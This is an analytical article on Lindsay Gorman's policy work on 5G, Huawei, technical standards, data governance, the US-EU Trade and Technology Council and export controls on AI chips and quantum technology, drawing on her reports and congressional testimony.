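# Lindsay Gorman's Work on Emerging Technology at the Alliance for Securing Democracy and the German Marshall Fund

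## The Alliance for Securing Democracy and the first work on 5G, standards and data, 2019–2021

Lindsay Gorman is an American physicist and policy analyst who writes about technological competition between democracies and China. She did her early work on the subject at the Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD), a German Marshall Fund (GMF) project on authoritarian interference in democracies. GMF is a US think tank and grant-maker that works on US-European relations. ASD had staff in Washington and Brussels and got most of its money from foundations and individual donors. According to its *Mission Statement*, it took none from social media companies. ASD merged into another organisation in January 2026.

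ASD first worked on Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election. In August 2017 it launched Hamilton 68, a dashboard that tracked posts from some 600 Twitter accounts linked to Russian influence operations. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A View from the Digital Trenches*, ASD did so because neither the government nor the companies had mounted a robust response. In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi, working from Twitter's internal records, charged that many of the accounts belonged to ordinary Americans, Canadians and Britons. Soave (2023) covered the story in Reason magazine, and Fox News reported that the Washington Post later made what the Post called minor corrections to old articles. In its *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard 2017-2018*, ASD replied that it had always stated in its published method that some accounts were real users and many were outside Russia,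 and that journalists had often left this out.

Gorman linked telecommunications equipment to election trolls by reasoning that networks are the base layer for all communication, so whoever shapes them could influence what people read and hear.

Before working on technology policy, Gorman studied physics at Princeton and applied physics at Stanford, and published in Nature Physics on topological insulators, materials that conduct electricity on their surface but not inside. In 2007 she joined a team in the Urban Challenge, a contest for self-driving cars held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. She told Congress in 2023 that the team reverse-engineered a standard Ford and fitted it with radar and sensors, and that she programmed its computer vision. She later held policy jobs at the White House science office, in the office of Senator Mark Warner, and at the National Academy of Sciences,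 where, according to ChinaFile, she supported unofficial talks with Chinese and Russian experts on nuclear and cyber security. She also advised Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture, on 5G, and contributed work on technical standards to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to develop a cyber strategy.

### What the builder of a network gains

5G is a set of technical rules that fix which radio frequencies a network uses and how phones, antennas and base stations pass data between them. It promised speeds 10 to 100 times those of 4G, shorter delays and room for far more connected devices, from street lights to cars. In January 2020 Gorman explained why 5G was a security matter in *5G Is Where China and the West Finally Diverge* (2020), an article for The Atlantic that Nextgov republished. She wrote that the public saw 5G as a consumer product, while governments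 saw it as a trade dispute. In one survey, seven in ten Americans said they would wait for a routine upgrade before getting a 5G phone. In 2018 President Trump had backed down from national-security sanctions on the Chinese equipment maker ZTE to help trade talks, and Europeans could not tell whether he would do the same with Huawei, another Chinese equipment maker. Both views made it easy to dismiss American warnings as protectionism. The warnings had also been poorly received in Europe, where The Wilson Quarterly (2020) described officials as shocked that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo presented 5G as a loyalty test.

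Later that year, Gorman expanded the case at length in *A Future Internet for Democracies* (2020). Broadly, she argued that a company that builds a network gains access to what passes through it, and that its home government gains leverage over everyone who depends on the network. She also argued that, because the equipment comes with applications, training and technical standards, the company and the government gain a say in the rules by which other societies use the technology.

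In January 2020 the head of France's cybersecurity agency said that there was no "Huawei smoking gun" in Europe, which seemed to weaken the access claim. Gorman answered that looking for a back door in today's equipment is the wrong test. 5G moves more of the network into software, which vendors update remotely, so a vendor can introduce a weakness after any inspection. Senator Warner similarly said that any supposedly safe Chinese product is "one firmware update away" from being an insecure one. British inspectors who had Huawei's source code reported in 2019 that they could not be confident it was the code actually running in British networks. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires firms to comply with the state's demands for data. The argument rests on what a vendor could do, so it does not depend on proof that Huawei had done it.

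Gorman's main example of leverage was Vietnam. After a clash over the South China Sea in 2014, Chinese investors froze energy projects there, and in 2016 hackers whom investigators traced to mainland China took over screens and sound systems at the Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City airports. Gorman argued that if Chinese firms ran the networks themselves, Beijing could threaten to switch them off, and that the threat alone would be useful in peacetime. In the Atlantic article she compared this with Europe's reliance on Russian gas and Gazprom's pipelines. The comparison is apt, but the Vietnamese evidence is indirect, since it concerns investment and a break-in by outsiders, and in neither case did a supplier turn off a network it had built. Nor did a supplier do so in another of her examples, the Chinese ambassador's warning to Germany in December 2019 of "consequences" for a Huawei ban, which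 relied on the importance of the Chinese market to German carmakers.

The third step, rules, rests on what Huawei sells on top of its networks. The Brazilian state of Bahia invested $100 million in a police command centre with Huawei technology, and its security chief said in a Huawei video that the police would not wait for a crime to happen before acting. Gorman also pointed to Kenya, Tanzania, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, which adopted harsh cybercrime laws after installing Huawei's 4G equipment and surveillance software. The timing does not show that Huawei influenced those laws, because governments that want to watch their citizens may buy the technology and pass the laws for that reason alone.

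### Huawei as the worked example

In the 1990s, the North American firms Lucent and Nortel dominated the telecommunications equipment market. By the end of the 2000s, Nortel had gone bankrupt and Lucent had been sold. When 5G arrived, no American company with significant market share made the base stations and routers, and operators that wanted an alternative to Huawei had to choose among Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. Gorman told Congress in 2023 that this history reflected apathy among democracies as much as Chinese subsidies.

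The Wall Street Journal had estimated Chinese state support for Huawei at as much as $75 billion, which Gorman's October report changed to "over" $75 billion. She wrote that Huawei could undercut its competitors by 20 to 30 percent. Theft also helped Huawei, according to US prosecutors. In their indictments, they alleged that its headquarters pressed engineers for months to copy Tappy, T-Mobile's phone-testing robot, until one of them left with its arm in his bag. Huawei said the engineer had acted alone. Prosecutors also alleged that the company had a bonus scheme for employees who brought in other companies' secrets.

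Gorman worried most about 6G, the next generation of networks. Telecom companies fund research from equipment sales, so if Huawei kept taking market share, its rivals might not survive to bid for 6G. A country that had meant to limit Chinese vendors to 35 percent of its network could then end up relying on them for 80 or 90 percent.

The 35 percent figure comes from Britain, which in January 2020 allowed Huawei to supply that share of the outer network but kept it out of the sensitive parts. Close allies disagreed about whether such a partition could work. Simeon Gilding, who had run signals intelligence and offensive cyber operations for Australia, wrote that the Australians had tried to design such controls and failed. In July Britain changed course, barring new Huawei equipment after December 2020 and requiring its removal from 5G networks by 2027. France arranged for licences to lapse,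 which would effectively exclude Huawei by 2028, while Spain gave the company a security clearance.

Adam Segal, a China specialist, told the magazine of CKGSB, a Chinese business school, that he was not convinced 5G was such an existential threat to the West. He said the services that would run on 5G had not yet appeared and that American firms would be competitive in them. According to the same article, Ericsson, not Huawei, was the largest supplier of 5G hardware at the time.

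### How standards are made, and who makes them

Equipment from different makers works together only if it follows the same specification. Companies write the specification for mobile networks in the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a partnership of seven standards organisations from Asia, Europe and the United States. Any member of one of the seven is a member of 3GPP. Engineers examine features in working groups, decide by consensus or, failing that, by vote, and publish the results in numbered releases. The first full 5G standard was Release 15. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 193 member states and more than 900 companies and other bodies, sets the targets for speed and delay that 3GPP works towards and formally adopts many of the finished standards.

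Gorman's *The U.S. Needs to Get in the Standards Game*, which Lawfare published on April 2, 2020, opens with a 3GPP vote from 2016. The engineers had to choose an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors introduced by the radio link. Qualcomm backed low-density parity-check codes, Huawei backed polar codes, and there was a third option. Qualcomm won the first vote with the support of Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker. At a later meeting, on a second part of the standard, Lenovo voted for polar codes and they won. According to Gorman, there was an outcry in China between the two votes over Lenovo's "unpatriotic vote". Lenovo's founder explained that Chinese companies should be united and not let outsiders play them off against one another. But he published that statement in 2018, more than a year after the vote, so it is better evidence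 of the political climate around Lenovo than of why its delegates voted as they did in 2016.

Money is one reason a government should care about technical standards. A company whose patents end up in a standard collects fees from everyone who implements it. Qualcomm took $5.2 billion from licensing in 2018, more than a fifth of its revenue. By early 2019 Huawei held 1,529 patents essential to 5G, the most of any firm, so even a country that banned its equipment would still be paying it. China had its own reasons to want its firms' patents in standards, since those firms had long been paying fees to others, as War on the Rocks pointed out.

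The other reason is that standards can build policy choices into technology. In June 2019 the ITU adopted a ZTE and China Mobile design for smart street lights that provides for adding video surveillance. In September Huawei proposed "New IP" to replace the Internet Protocol, the addressing rules that every online device follows. Critics feared that New IP would let a government cut off individual users with a "shut-up command". Richard Li, of Huawei's US subsidiary, promoted New IP while chairing the ITU group doing preparatory work for 6G.

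Gorman argued in Lawfare that democracies should coordinate by sending more people to these bodies, sharing information about what Chinese delegations were pushing, and bringing their own proposals, for instance on the security of connected devices and on limits to state access to citizens' data. She also argued that they should decide where industry could continue to lead alone. In October she reported that 3GPP had 174 China-based members and 93 from the United States, and that the ITU's groups on emerging technology had twice as many Chinese as American chairs.

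*America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, calls such counts the wrong measure. A chair can set the agenda and the order of speakers but cannot carry a proposal through that way. Gorman had conceded part of this in an endnote on disputes over how to measure patent power. The polar-code affair suggests a middle position, since bloc voting did win Huawei something, but only one part of one standard. Gorman's own advice was also not entirely consistent. She wanted Washington to keep politics out of technical bodies as far as possible, but she also wanted the US standards agency to look into alternatives to polar codes because of how China had won the vote.

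### The proposals of October 2020

The German Marshall Fund published *A Future Internet for Democracies*, written solely by Gorman, on October 27, 2020. Many of its 47 recommendations concern organisation, such as creating a technology directorate in the White House's National Security Council and appointing a director for the future internet, who would start planning for 6G at once. Others concern the D10, a club of ten democracies that Britain had suggested. The D10 would certify networks as trusted under the Prague Proposals, a set of principles from 2019 that weigh, among other things, the rule of law in a vendor's home country. It would also consider that certification when countries applied to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich market democracies. NATO members could count part of their excess spending on secure 5G towards the alliance's target of 2 percent of GDP.

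The report offers little on price. Gorman backed Open RAN, a design with open interfaces and more software that lets operators mix suppliers and newcomers compete. She also backed a $500 million multilateral fund to speed up the deployment of trusted networks around the world, an amount equal to less than 1 percent of the state support she attributed to Huawei. She accepted that much of the developing world would not ban the company and proposed safeguards for those countries instead.

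Gorman pursued one smaller recommendation further, a law requiring American companies to report breaches. Companies had kept quiet about Chinese theft for decades because they feared losing business in China. In May 2021, she and Amber Frankland argued for disclosure in Just Security.

ASD had published a second report in October 2020, *Linking Values and Strategy*, written by a bipartisan task force of 30 led by Eric Edelman and Avril Haines. It treats technology as one of four fields of competition, alongside politics, the economy and information. Gorman is not among the members whom ASD listed, but several of the 24 recommendations match hers: the technology directorate, a State Department bureau for cyberspace and emerging technology, and more work in standards bodies. The task force's membership mattered at least as much as the report's text, because within months of its release two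 members held senior posts, Jake Sullivan as national security adviser and Haines as director of national intelligence.

### Data, and the trouble with two camps

Gorman's *China's Data Ambitions*, an essay published by the National Bureau of Asian Research in August 2021, after she had left ASD, moved from networks to the data they carry. In 2020 China's leadership had added data to land, labour, capital and technology as a factor of production. She described a one-way policy under which data from inside China must stay there unless the state approves the transfer, while Chinese companies gather data abroad. Huawei boasted of smart-city and "safe city" systems in 160 cities. One of its partners, GTCOM, collects material in more than 65 languages and belongs to a state enterprise under the Communist Party's propaganda department. The University of Virginia's *China's AI/ML Data Environment*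 (2025) describes how China has since gone further by setting up a National Data Bureau.

She weighed two responses. The first is a US privacy law that would apply to every platform, whatever its country of origin. It would protect users, but it relies on their consent, and people do not think about national security when they click "agree". The second would single out "covered countries", including China, for extra scrutiny.

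The second response invites the most serious objection to the whole body of work, which is that democracies that sort technology by the government behind it help to break up the internet they mean to defend, and excuse their own conduct. The Bush Center's *Strengthening the backbone* treats fragmentation as the danger and argues that democracies should defend a network that all are free to join. The United States had also failed to protect personal data. In July 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending such data there because US surveillance law did not protect Europeans adequately. Gorman makes a similar complaint about Chinese vendors. Her October report includes examples that support the objection. One of its imagined scenes of 5G surveillance features a woman in New York whom both government and companies track by her face, and the report notes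 that France and Spain had bought Chinese surveillance equipment.

In the 2021 essay, Gorman answered the charge of "authoritarian mimicry" by saying that her model stays open to technology from all but a handful of authoritarian states, whereas Beijing's is closed by design. She also stressed independent courts, since Chinese privacy law restrains companies but not the state. In 2020 she had called for a federal data protection law, partly to separate American "surveillance capitalism" further from Chinese state control. Her answer on mimicry seems right, since excluding a few vendors for stated reasons differs from building a national firewall. It is weaker on fragmentation, because the 2021 essay also describes a Chinese draft law that allows retaliation against countries that discriminate against Chinese products, and each round of retaliation divides the network further. Her answer on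 democracies' own surveillance depended on a privacy law that the United States did not have.

### Huawei and Western standards policy since

Huawei remained a major 5G supplier despite the bans. Gorman told Congress in 2023 that its 5G technology was in over 50 countries, and *China Is Still Winning* (2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs, calls it the world's largest provider of 5G networks and well placed for 6G. The Hinrich Foundation's *Wiring 6G World* counts the established position of Huawei and ZTE among China's advantages in 6G. Gorman's forecast that exclusion by rich countries would not be enough has therefore held up well. Her darker scenario, in which no trusted suppliers were left, has not happened, as Ericsson and Nokia are still in business.

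On standards, Washington moved towards her position. The defence act for 2021 directed the State and Commerce Departments and the communications regulator to consider how to strengthen American representation in standards bodies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening U.S. Engagement in International Standards Bodies* (2021), which proposed ways to do this, cites both of Gorman's 2020 pieces on the subject. In 2022 the ITU's members elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to succeed the Chinese secretary-general whom Gorman had criticised, and in 2023 the White House issued a national standards strategy. In February 2024 the United States and partner governments committed to shared principles for 6G, as reported in CircleID's *6G Collaboration by U.S. and Allies Against Authoritarian Control* (2024). Agreeing on principles is easier than shaping the specifications, which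 company engineers, many of them from Huawei, still write in working groups.

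## White House work and proposals for cooperation with Europe, 2021–2023

In 2021 Gorman joined the Biden White House as a senior adviser at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. None of her published biographies gives dates for this work, but Just Security still described her as a fellow at the Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) when she wrote for it in May 2021, and ASD was publishing her commentary again by the eve of the November 2022 midterm elections. She had apparently worked at the science office before, since an undated ITIF biography written during her first years at ASD already lists a job there.

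According to GMF's staff biography, *Lindsay Gorman*, she "founded and led" the artificial intelligence workstream of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council and was "principal architect" of the Advancing Technology for Democracy agenda. The witness biography that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission printed in 2023 makes both claims in almost the same words, so it is not independent confirmation. Gorman herself was a little more modest, telling the Commission that she had been on the team that set up the Council and had been the US lead for its AI work.

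### What the White House projects produced

The United States and the European Union created the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in June 2021, after several years of disputes over steel tariffs and taxes on American technology companies. Its ten working groups covered subjects from technical standards to export controls, and senior ministers met about every six months to approve the groups' results. At their first meeting, in Pittsburgh in September 2021, the ministers promised to develop AI that respects "universal human rights and shared democratic values".

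Testing a product against that promise requires agreed definitions, and settling them became the AI group's main job. In December 2022, when Gorman was already back at ASD, the two sides published a Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI and Risk Management. Its three tasks were to develop a common vocabulary, work together on international standards and measuring tools, and find a way to track AI risks as they emerge. By May 2023 the experts had agreed on definitions for 65 terms. The group also produced a joint study of AI's effects on work. The roadmap bound neither side to any rule, but it might one day allow a company to satisfy both European law and American guidelines with a single set of tests.

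President Biden announced the Advancing Technology for Democracy agenda in December 2021 at the first Summit for Democracy, an online meeting of about a hundred governments. One part, the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, began with the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway, and aimed to keep surveillance tools away from governments that would use them for repression. In March 2023 it produced a voluntary code of conduct, in which about two dozen governments promised to consider human rights when they license exports of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Each government still decides its own licences under its own laws.

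Another part was a series of challenges for "democracy-affirming" technologies, the White House's name for products with values such as privacy, free expression and accountability built in. The State Department and Spain's IE University ran one of them, Tech4Democracy, as a contest for start-ups in several regions of the world. Such contests can find inventors and give them publicity, but they do little to lower prices, and low prices had won Huawei many of its customers.

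The United States and Britain also offered prizes, worth $1.6 million in all, for AI that learns from sensitive data without exposing it. Entrants tried to detect financial crime in artificial payment records or predict who would catch a disease in a pandemic. Other teams then tried to extract private information from the entries. The governments announced the winners in March 2023.

The prizes centred on federated learning, a method that lets organisations train a model together without sharing their records. For example, three banks could use it to train a model that recognises fraud. A central server sends each bank the same starting model. Each bank trains the model on its own transactions, which adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The bank then sends back only those adjustments. The server averages them, usually giving more weight to banks with more data, and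 sends out the updated model for another round. After many rounds, the model has learned from all three banks' transactions.

The changes can still reveal information about the underlying records, so designers add further protection. In one scheme, each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, which one bank adds to its change and the other subtracts. If the true changes to one parameter are 2, 4 and 9, the server might receive 10, 6 and −1. It cannot recover any bank's figure from these, but they still add up to 15 because the secret numbers cancel out. Designers can also add random noise that does not cancel out, which hides any single customer's influence on the finished model but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

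The method appeals to democracies because hospitals or banks in different countries could get much of the benefit of pooled data without breaking privacy law. That is a partial answer to China's policy of large-scale data collection, which Gorman had described in 2021. But the method protects only the people in the training data, not the people on whom the model is later used, and a police force could train a face-recognition system the same way.

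### The testimony of June 2023

On June 15, 2023, Gorman testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In her written statement, *European Approaches and Transatlantic Opportunities for Emerging Technology Competitiveness* (Gorman, 2023), she argued that American and European views on technological competition with China were moving "unequivocally" closer. Her best evidence was a speech that March by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who said that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to put China at the centre of the international order. Von der Leyen proposed to "de-risk" the relationship by making Europe's economy more resilient, using existing trade defences more firmly, creating new ones for sensitive technologies, and working with partners. Washington had adopted the term, and its strategy had similar parts. Both sides were also subsidising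 strategic industries. The EU planned to put $43 billion of public and private money into semiconductors and double its share of world production to 20 percent by 2030. Gorman noted that many people doubted the target, and in 2025 the EU's auditors reported that the European Commission expected a share of only 11.7 percent.

She also described three differences. Competition with China drove American technology policy, whereas the EU mainly wanted to be a technological power in its own right. Europeans still distrusted the United States, particularly its technology companies. The United States had also gone further with measures against China, such as export controls, while the EU preferred "country-agnostic" rules, which apply to companies from any country.

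Other witnesses in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Europe, the United States, and Relations with China* (2023) suggested that the convergence was limited. Janka Oertel of the European Council on Foreign Relations said that it was strongest between Brussels and Washington. When her organisation polled people in eleven EU countries about a conflict over Taiwan, an average of 62 percent wanted to stay neutral and 23 percent wanted to support the United States. She also said that many European observers saw American controls on advanced chips as an attempt to hold China back. Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought the two sides were moving separately in the same direction, without taking much account of each other. Gorman herself had limited part of her claim to the European Commission and acknowledged differences among member states,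 whose governments hold many of the powers she wanted Europe to use.

#### Investment and stolen technology

Commissioner Randall Schriver suggested to Gorman that Europeans were keen to cooperate on innovation but reluctant about defensive measures, which several of her proposals involved. Gorman agreed, saying that European policy had grown out of a wish to lead in technology and regulation, and that new defensive tools had to work across 27 member states. García-Herrero pointed out that the EU had coordinated its screening of incoming foreign investment only since October 2020, and that the arrangement was not compulsory. In a case involving the port of Hamburg, the investment was approved even though the coordinated review had opposed it.

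Gorman nevertheless recommended that the two sides coordinate outbound investment screening, in which a government reviews what its own investors put into sensitive technology abroad. She thought the timing was good because neither had settled on a system. Two months later, Biden ordered restrictions on such investment in China. The European Commission went only as far as recommending, in January 2025, that member states review their companies' outbound investments.

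Gorman also proposed a new export control regime for emerging technologies that would take human rights abuses into account, and a joint US-EU centre to measure how much technology was leaking to China. Nobody had a good estimate of what technology theft cost Europe, although investigators had recently traced a hacking campaign against about 30 companies to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML had found that a former employee in China had taken data. Shared figures from the centre might have been more persuasive to reluctant governments than American warnings about Huawei had been.

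#### Rules for AI

The EU's AI Act was still a draft when Gorman testified. It sorted AI systems by risk, and would ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and require checks on high-risk systems, such as those in policing or medical devices, before they went on sale. Chatbots would have to meet transparency rules, and most other systems would face no new obligations. American policy was also based on risk, but its main documents, a risk framework from the US standards agency and a White House "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", were voluntary. Gorman treated this as the central difference. She recommended that Congress look for areas where American rules could match European ones, so that democracies could offer other countries a common model.

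She saw China's approach as the alternative. Draft Chinese rules from April 2023 required generative AI to reflect "socialist core values" and made providers responsible for what their systems produced. She warned that American companies could spread such limits too. Midjourney, an American image generator, blocked pictures of Xi Jinping while allowing satire of other leaders, and its chief executive had said that access for people in China mattered more than the ability to make satire. Gorman wanted the TTC to address free expression alongside the usual concerns about deepfakes and biased algorithms. She also asked Congress to support privacy-preserving AI and content authenticity systems, which record where an image or video came from and how it has been altered.

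#### Standards

Gorman urged democracies in 2020 to do more in standards bodies. At the Commission's hearing, Commissioner Michael Wessel asked whether they could. He said Western engineers looked for the best technology regardless of who won, while the Chinese brought a competitive strategy. Gorman defended leaving standards to industry, provided governments watched for state-backed manipulation. She said governments could steer companies with incentives and help smaller firms take part, without sending officials to "duke it out at these meetings". She made an exception for the UN's ITU, where governments take part directly and where she said China had corrupted the process.

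Tim Rühlig of the German Council on Foreign Relations once shared Gorman's confidence in industry but had lost some of it. He doubted that companies with large interests in China would defend national security against their own commercial advantage. He therefore wanted public officials to take part in discussions of security, and funding for civil society groups to defend values such as privacy. He also said that many companies considered the ITU secondary and did the serious technical work elsewhere. Rühlig's argument is stronger on security, since Gorman's incentives would lead more companies to take part without changing what they want. He was just as wary of politicising standards, though, and he gave Americans a reason to be careful about country-agnostic rules. The EU was trying to reduce the influence of non-European companies in its telecommunications standards body, mainly because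 of China, and the change also affected American companies.

#### Data and apps

Commissioner Jacob Helberg asked whether the United States should distrust Chinese apps until they proved trustworthy. Gorman opposed trusting them by default, citing a long record of Chinese espionage, but said the degree of suspicion should depend on an app's reach, the data it collected and its possible influence. Shopping apps worried her less than TikTok, which had promoted election information to American users during the 2022 midterms. She recommended a risk-based framework for "autocratic apps" that a small group of countries could adopt together, starting with legislators in the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China.

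This proposal is in tension with Gorman's advice that Congress copy Europe's country-agnostic approach to privacy. She explained that privacy law deals with data and cannot deal with propaganda. That is a fair reason to have two laws, but the second would still start with an app's country of origin, and the EU had tried to avoid that kind of rule.

Gorman favoured "data free flow with trust", an idea Japan had promoted in the G7. Democracies would share data across borders freely with one another and carefully with countries like China. Carolyn Bartholomew, who chaired the Commission, asked whether this might discourage the United States from limiting how much data companies collected at home. Gorman thought it would not, because collection and transfer are separate questions, but she acknowledged that limiting collection would need its own law.

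Aaron Friedberg, who co-chaired the hearing, told the witnesses that they were all describing "value-based blocs". García-Herrero accepted the description for clean energy, where she thought a new group of producers would need some protection from Chinese competition. Rühlig feared that Friedberg might be right. He warned that if democracies shut China out of standards bodies, China would spread its standards outside them, and that poorer countries did not want to choose a side. Gorman answered that democracies had once wrongly assumed the internet would favour freedom by itself. She said they need not exclude countries between democracy and autocracy, and should offer them technology that left them in control of their own data. Her approach would make such a bloc easier to join, but it leaves open what happens to countries that want to buy from both sides.

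### Did the Trade and Technology Council work?

Gorman knew that critics found the TTC slow and disliked its reliance on non-binding agreements. She replied that international bodies take time to build, that enthusiasm on both sides mattered, and that the EU and India had copied the model. She was well informed but not neutral, because she had helped build the TTC, and the enthusiasm and imitation she cited show only that governments liked the idea.

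Export controls are the best evidence that the Council was useful. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and European officials already knew each other from the TTC's working group, and they agreed on sweeping controls within days. The invasion prompted the controls, but the contacts probably saved time. On AI, work towards a transatlantic code of conduct contributed to a voluntary code for developers that the G7 published in October 2023. The two sides also adopted a common vision for 6G in April 2024, which Gorman had hoped would prevent another dispute between them like the one over Huawei.

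The Council did much less about conflicts between its own members. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included tax credits for electric cars assembled in North America, and European governments saw it as a threat to their industry. The United States and the EU set up a separate task force to deal with the dispute. They failed to reach a lasting settlement on steel and aluminium. The critics' strongest point is that a forum for trade and technology had little effect when serious money was at stake.

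Gorman's first recommendation was for Congress to give the TTC its own budget line for five to ten years, to protect it from "changing political winds". The political change she warned about came in 2025, when the Trump administration took office and did not continue the ministerial meetings, the sixth of which had been held in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. A budget line could have paid for staff and kept experts in touch, but the new administration could still have declined to attend ministerial meetings.

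Technology cooperation became part of a trade deal in August 2025, when the United States and the EU issued a joint statement that set a 15 percent American tariff on most European goods. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and to align its technology security rules with American ones, to prevent leakage to "destinations of concern". Gorman had wanted that kind of alignment in 2023, but she had expected it to come from trust between officials. The United States next pursued Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains under its leadership. By then, some Europeans feared an American "kill switch" in the technology they were buying.

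## Testimony on controlling technology and securing networks, 2023–2024

On July 26, 2023, six weeks after her evidence to the US-China Commission, Gorman testified before the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Much of the discussion in the committee's transcript, *Commanding Heights* (2023), is about theft. The chairman, Mike Gallagher, compared American research funding to pouring billions of dollars into a bucket with holes in it. Gorman was at least as concerned with maintaining that funding as with preventing theft.

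Gorman argued that, contrary to common belief, private companies do not produce American innovation on their own. In her prepared statement, the German Marshall Fund's *Ensuring US Leadership in the Critical and Emerging Technologies*, she credited public research programmes in the United States and Europe with almost all the breakthroughs behind the iPhone, including touch screens, GPS and the internet. She told the committee that some investments are too risky even for venture capitalists. Josh Wolfe, a venture capitalist who testified beside her, agreed that firms like his would not pay for undirected research.

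Andy Barr, a Republican from Kentucky, accepted some public funding of basic science but feared that it would grow into an industrial policy modelled on Chinese central planning and displace private capital. Wolfe's answer largely resolves the concern about basic research, since private investors do not fund it anyway. Barr's concern applies more to Gorman's prepared statement, in which she also asked for "an iterative process to direct modern industrial policy". Low appropriations from Congress were a more immediate obstacle. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 called for $15 billion for the National Science Foundation. Congress had given the foundation about $9.8 billion, and House Republicans were proposing less.

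Gorman also wanted more H-1B visas for skilled workers and a larger Optional Practical Training programme, which lets foreign graduates work in the United States temporarily. Seth Moulton, another Democrat, said that foreign students earned more than 60 percent of American doctorates in computer science and that many could not stay. William Evanina, a former head of US counterintelligence, warned that Beijing used the visa system to place spies. The two positions are compatible if officials can vet applicants well, but Evanina could not say how well the State Department vetted them.

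Gorman's proposals for allies included a joint biology project like the Human Genome Project, with built-in privacy protections, and a coalition to set rules for AI weapons. Carlos Gimenez, a Republican, replied that China would break any rules and that only American dominance would deter it. Gorman agreed that competitiveness came first but doubted that the United States could keep a lead large enough to neutralise the threat of Chinese autonomous weapons.

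### Counting who leads

Gorman told the committee that China led in 37 of the 44 technologies tracked by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, but added that there was "no definitive accounting". ASPI ranks countries by their research papers. For each technology, it takes the most-cited 10 percent of papers published over five years and counts how many each country produced. Even with Gorman's caveat, most listeners would have taken the figure to mean that China had the better technology.

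*ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), an article on ASPI's own commentary site, The Strategist, explains that the count measures research effort and indicates a country's future capability rather than its present one. It cannot show whether a country's factories can make a product reliably, and it misses research that companies keep secret. In the latest count, for 2021 to 2025, The Strategist put China first in 69 of 74 technologies, up from 66 a year earlier. China had just overtaken the United States in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, but a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP still described China's AI models as lagging.

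The long-term change is harder to dismiss. As Coughter reported for SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, of 64 technologies, the United States led in 60 in 2003–2007 and China led in 57 in 2019–2023.

Members at the July hearing also saw a chart based on a Chinese newspaper's list of 35 "chokepoint" technologies for which China depended on foreigners. The leading companies in 25 of them were American. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about one of these, lidar, a laser sensing technology used in self-driving cars. Gorman answered that the list dated from about 2018, when American companies nearly dominated the lidar market. She said Chinese companies now made lidar too and were moving to a newer solid-state design. She warned that controlling a technology China can already get elsewhere may simply open a gap in the market for Chinese companies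 to fill.

### Techno-economic statecraft

In her January 18 written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *National Security Challenges*, Gorman (2024) set out a doctrine she called techno-economic statecraft. Its defensive tools include export controls, sanctions, tariffs, investment screening, research security and prosecutions for theft. She wanted the government to choose its objectives first and then use these tools alongside research funding. She argued that staying ahead of China was no longer enough, and that the United States should also hold China back in a few technologies that multiply a country's other strengths.

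Many of the existing tools dated from a time when the main worry was weapons of mass destruction, and Gorman gave three reasons why they no longer fit:

- **There is no clear line between civilian and military use.** Uranium becomes weapons-grade above a certain level of enrichment, which inspectors can measure. AI and quantum computing have no such threshold. The same quantum computer could help chemists or break the encryption that protects messages to submarines.
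- **China mixes civilian and military work on purpose.** Under its policy of military-civil fusion, companies and the armed forces share people, research and infrastructure, so a promise of civilian use means little.
- **Some of the dangers are not military.** They include human rights abuses, authoritarian values built into technology, and dependence on Chinese supplies.

The last reason applies more to allies' laws than to American law, since the Commerce Department had already put Chinese companies on the Entity List for surveillance of Uyghurs. In April 2026 the cybersecurity executive Dmitri Alperovitch argued for a broader reading of even the old weapons rules, which forbid "support" for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and for military intelligence. Because Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with the state, he argued, selling advanced AI chips to any of them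 could amount to such support. Military-civil fusion would then bring more sales under the old rules.

#### What a government could control

Gorman broke each technology down into its inputs. For AI these are data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad in moments, but advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. The American controls of October 7, 2022 therefore focused on chips and the machines that make them. They covered all of China, limited what Americans could do for Chinese chipmakers, and used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The Netherlands and Japan had adopted similar controls. Germany had not, although its companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML.

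Gorman called cloud computing a "glaring loophole". Export controls usually apply when a product crosses a border, but a company can use a chip without owning it. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could legally buy advanced American chips and rent time on them to a Chinese company, which could upload its data and software, train a model and download the result. The chips would never leave Malaysia, but the company would still get most of what the controls were meant to deny it.

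China led in large-scale quantum communication. Quantum key distribution sends an encryption key in particles of light, and intercepting the particles disturbs them, which reveals the eavesdropping. China launched the first satellite for this in 2016, with some German and EU funding, and in December 2023 Chinese and Russian scientists used it to exchange encrypted images. Gorman thought the more important race was to build a quantum computer that corrects its own errors and could break today's encryption. Proposed American investment rules covered quantum computers and parts such as their cooling systems. But researchers had not settled on the best design, so a government could easily control the wrong parts, which made forecasting essential.

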